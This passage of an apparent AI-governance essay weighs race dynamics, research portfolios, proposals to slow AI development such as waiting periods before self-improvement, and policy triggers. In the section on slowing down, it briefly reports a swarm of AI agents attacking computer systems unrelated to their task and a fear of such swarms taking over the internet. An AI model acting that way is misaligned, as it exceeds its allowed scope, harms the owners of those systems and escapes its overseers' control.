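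They decline to say what a country should do if its rival will race no matter what, because they don't think anyone is in that position. Supporters of racing can reply that a government can rarely tell whether its rival is open to persuasion, and that if it guesses wrong it gets the worst payoff in the table.

An agreement would reduce the need to guess if inspectors could check that each side was keeping to it. Suppose sanctions take 2 points from a country caught racing, and inspectors catch 60% of violations. The average penalty for racing is then 1.2 points, which makes restraint the better choice in the last column whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only 40%, a country that expects its rival to race still does better by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that there are few concrete proposals for sufficiently strong enforcement.

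They are less sure about deterrence, in which each state threatens to sabotage any project that comes too close to superintelligence. This could provide more time, but better algorithms and chips would eventually let dangerous projects run without huge data centres. If those projects also became too secure to hack, states might be able to threaten them only with missiles.

### How to divide research effort

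Dafoe argued that research funders, who also have to choose before they know the pathway, need a diverse portfolio. The more they expect a single superintelligent agent to emerge quickly, the more sense it makes to focus on safety research and on the few groups likely to build that agent. If the danger comes from many systems, or from ordinary AI changing economies and armies, funders also need specialists in fields such as competition law, nuclear deterrence and labour markets.

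Dividing researchers among pathways makes sense because each additional researcher on a topic usually adds less than the one before. Suppose the single-system pathway has a probability of 50%, the component pathway 30% and the tool race 20%, and that the benefit of research rises with the square root of the number of people doing it. The best way to divide 100 researchers is then about 66, 24 and 10, which gives 23% more expected benefit than putting all 100 on the most likely pathway. But if a topic needs at least 40 people to produce anything useful, the funder can cover only two topics and should leave out the tool race. Dafoe also warned against funding everything, and thought that taking more pathways seriously made it harder to set priorities.

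Some work is useful on every pathway. Better security for model weights would slow a thief who wanted a dominant system, a component or a hacking tool. Even if such work did only half as much good as research that helps on only one pathway, it would have the same expected value if that pathway had a 50% probability.

Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from things other than its findings, such as the expertise, contacts and credibility that people gain by doing it. He drew a comparison with nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early that they would need global control. But when countries tried to agree on such control in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on personalities, espionage and technical details that no one could have planned for. Experts who were ready to adapt and whom the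 negotiators trusted could have helped.

This is a form of option value. It also depends on timing, and Dafoe was writing in 2020. If the most important decisions are only a year or two away, a new doctoral student won't finish in time, and it makes more sense to move experienced people from neighbouring fields. A funder who is unsure about timing can fund some of both.

### Whether to slow down

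In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They thought the world might need "the option to buy time" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for it, though they didn't ask for a slowdown. They also said nobody was likely to slow down alone, because every company and country is under intense pressure to keep up.

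Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the statement and soon went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, he called for slower progress in AI capabilities because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He worried that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

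Amodei also explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn so much from current models that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. This opportunity to learn gives waiting enough option value to be worthwhile.

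In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and control over the pace of the most advanced AI. He argues that the chance of disaster depends on how people build and govern AI, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he wants to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. But he considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

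The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve future models. Suppose a new model would make a company's research 30% faster, and the company has to wait 75 days to use it. The research it does in those 75 days would have taken about 58 days with the new model, so the wait sets it back about 17 days. The delay would be more than five weeks if the model doubled the pace of research, and less than four days if it added only 5%.

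This makes a waiting period attractive to someone who doesn't know how strongly AI progress speeds up further progress. The wait slows development most when the single-system pathway is most likely, and has little downside otherwise. It is less useful on the component pathway, where a better orchestrator could speed up research without any new model. In a tool race, it might not cover the programs that matter.

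Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks the proposals don't go far enough. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives his group's estimates of how much delay each measure would cause.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
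| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians from very wide ranges, and they generously assume that the longer waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international deal is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. He would resume only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

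That plan has a clear rule for changing course, but deciding when the talks have failed is hard. Lifland's group estimated in 2026 that China was about seven months behind. If the United States paused for seven months and China carried on, most of that lead would be gone before anyone knew whether a deal was possible. Amodei's plan keeps the lead but gives China less reason to believe that the United States will hold back. Chinese critics already see it that way. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the campaign a "Cold War tactic". Amodei supports talks with China but also wants to keep the restrictions on selling it chips.

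David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of regulation and start-ups can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). A compliance bill of $20 million a year would take less than 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $30 billion, but all the revenue of one that earns $20 million. Exempting small models would answer much of this objection, but safety advocates point out that people can download some small models and customise them in ways that leave few safeguards.

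Sacks also argued in September that the companies could slow down without asking for anything in return, but a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he prefers product liability to government approval. Liability would spare start-ups the fixed costs of seeking approval, but it is weakest against disasters too large for any company to pay for.

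Anthropic's choices show how strong that pressure is. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to help build its successors, far less than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone. It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Lifland's group estimates this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. The extra security work may be worth more than the delay.

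The government has so far relied on voluntary promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a September agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the White House's terms as pressing ahead, self-policing and projecting optimism. By the start of December, VandeHei and Allen had seen no new laws or real enforcement.

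Slowing down also postpones the benefits of AI. Sytsma's estimate for RAND is that getting self-replicating agents a month earlier would be worth about 5% of a year's GDP, so a four-month delay would cost about 20%. If a catastrophe would cost ten years' GDP, the delay would have to lower its probability by at least two percentage points to be worthwhile. Amodei and Lifland would both expect a larger reduction if the time were used well, but neither has measured how much a month's delay improves safety.

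### What should trigger a change of policy

Governments can decide in advance which observations would make them change policy. This is easier before a crisis, when nobody yet knows whose plans the evidence will disrupt. The table suggests observations that would help tell the pathways apart.

| Observation | What it suggests | Change of policy |
|---|---|---|
| At several companies, each doubling of research speed comes sooner than the last | Single-system pathway | Longer waiting periods, and outside approval before training |
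| Networks of agents beat the best single agent on long tasks with equal compute | Component pathway | Extend monitoring and liability from models to networks |
| Armed forces shorten testing, or change how they hide nuclear weapons | Narrow-tool race | Crisis hotlines, and agreed limits on particular weapons |
| A rival merges its AI projects, stops publishing models and restricts researchers' travel | Race to AGI | Offer talks and inspections first, then protect the lead |
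| A rival accepts inspections and passes them | Cooperation is possible | Slow down further together |

How strong the evidence must be depends on the payoffs. In the example with the higher cost of preserving options, centralised development has the highest expected value once the probability of the single-system pathway passes 47%. Starting from equal probabilities, a single observation could be enough if it were 1.8 times as likely on that pathway as on either of the others. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed may not qualify, because a one-off jump would look the same. A further doubling in half the time would be much better evidence. A government should want more evidence than this calculation requires, because it would find a merged project hard to split up again.

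A good trigger also needs an independent assessor with enough time to measure it. Anthropic says it will postpone training again if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January, which leaves the company to judge itself. If an outside assessment took a month, it would fit within a 60-day waiting period but not a 14-day one.

Governments should be most cautious about acting on signs of a race to AGI, because responding to a false alarm can start the race. Wrongly lengthening a waiting period causes some delay, but a government can shorten it again. If it wrongly launches a crash programme, its rival may launch one too, which will then look like proof that the alarm was right.
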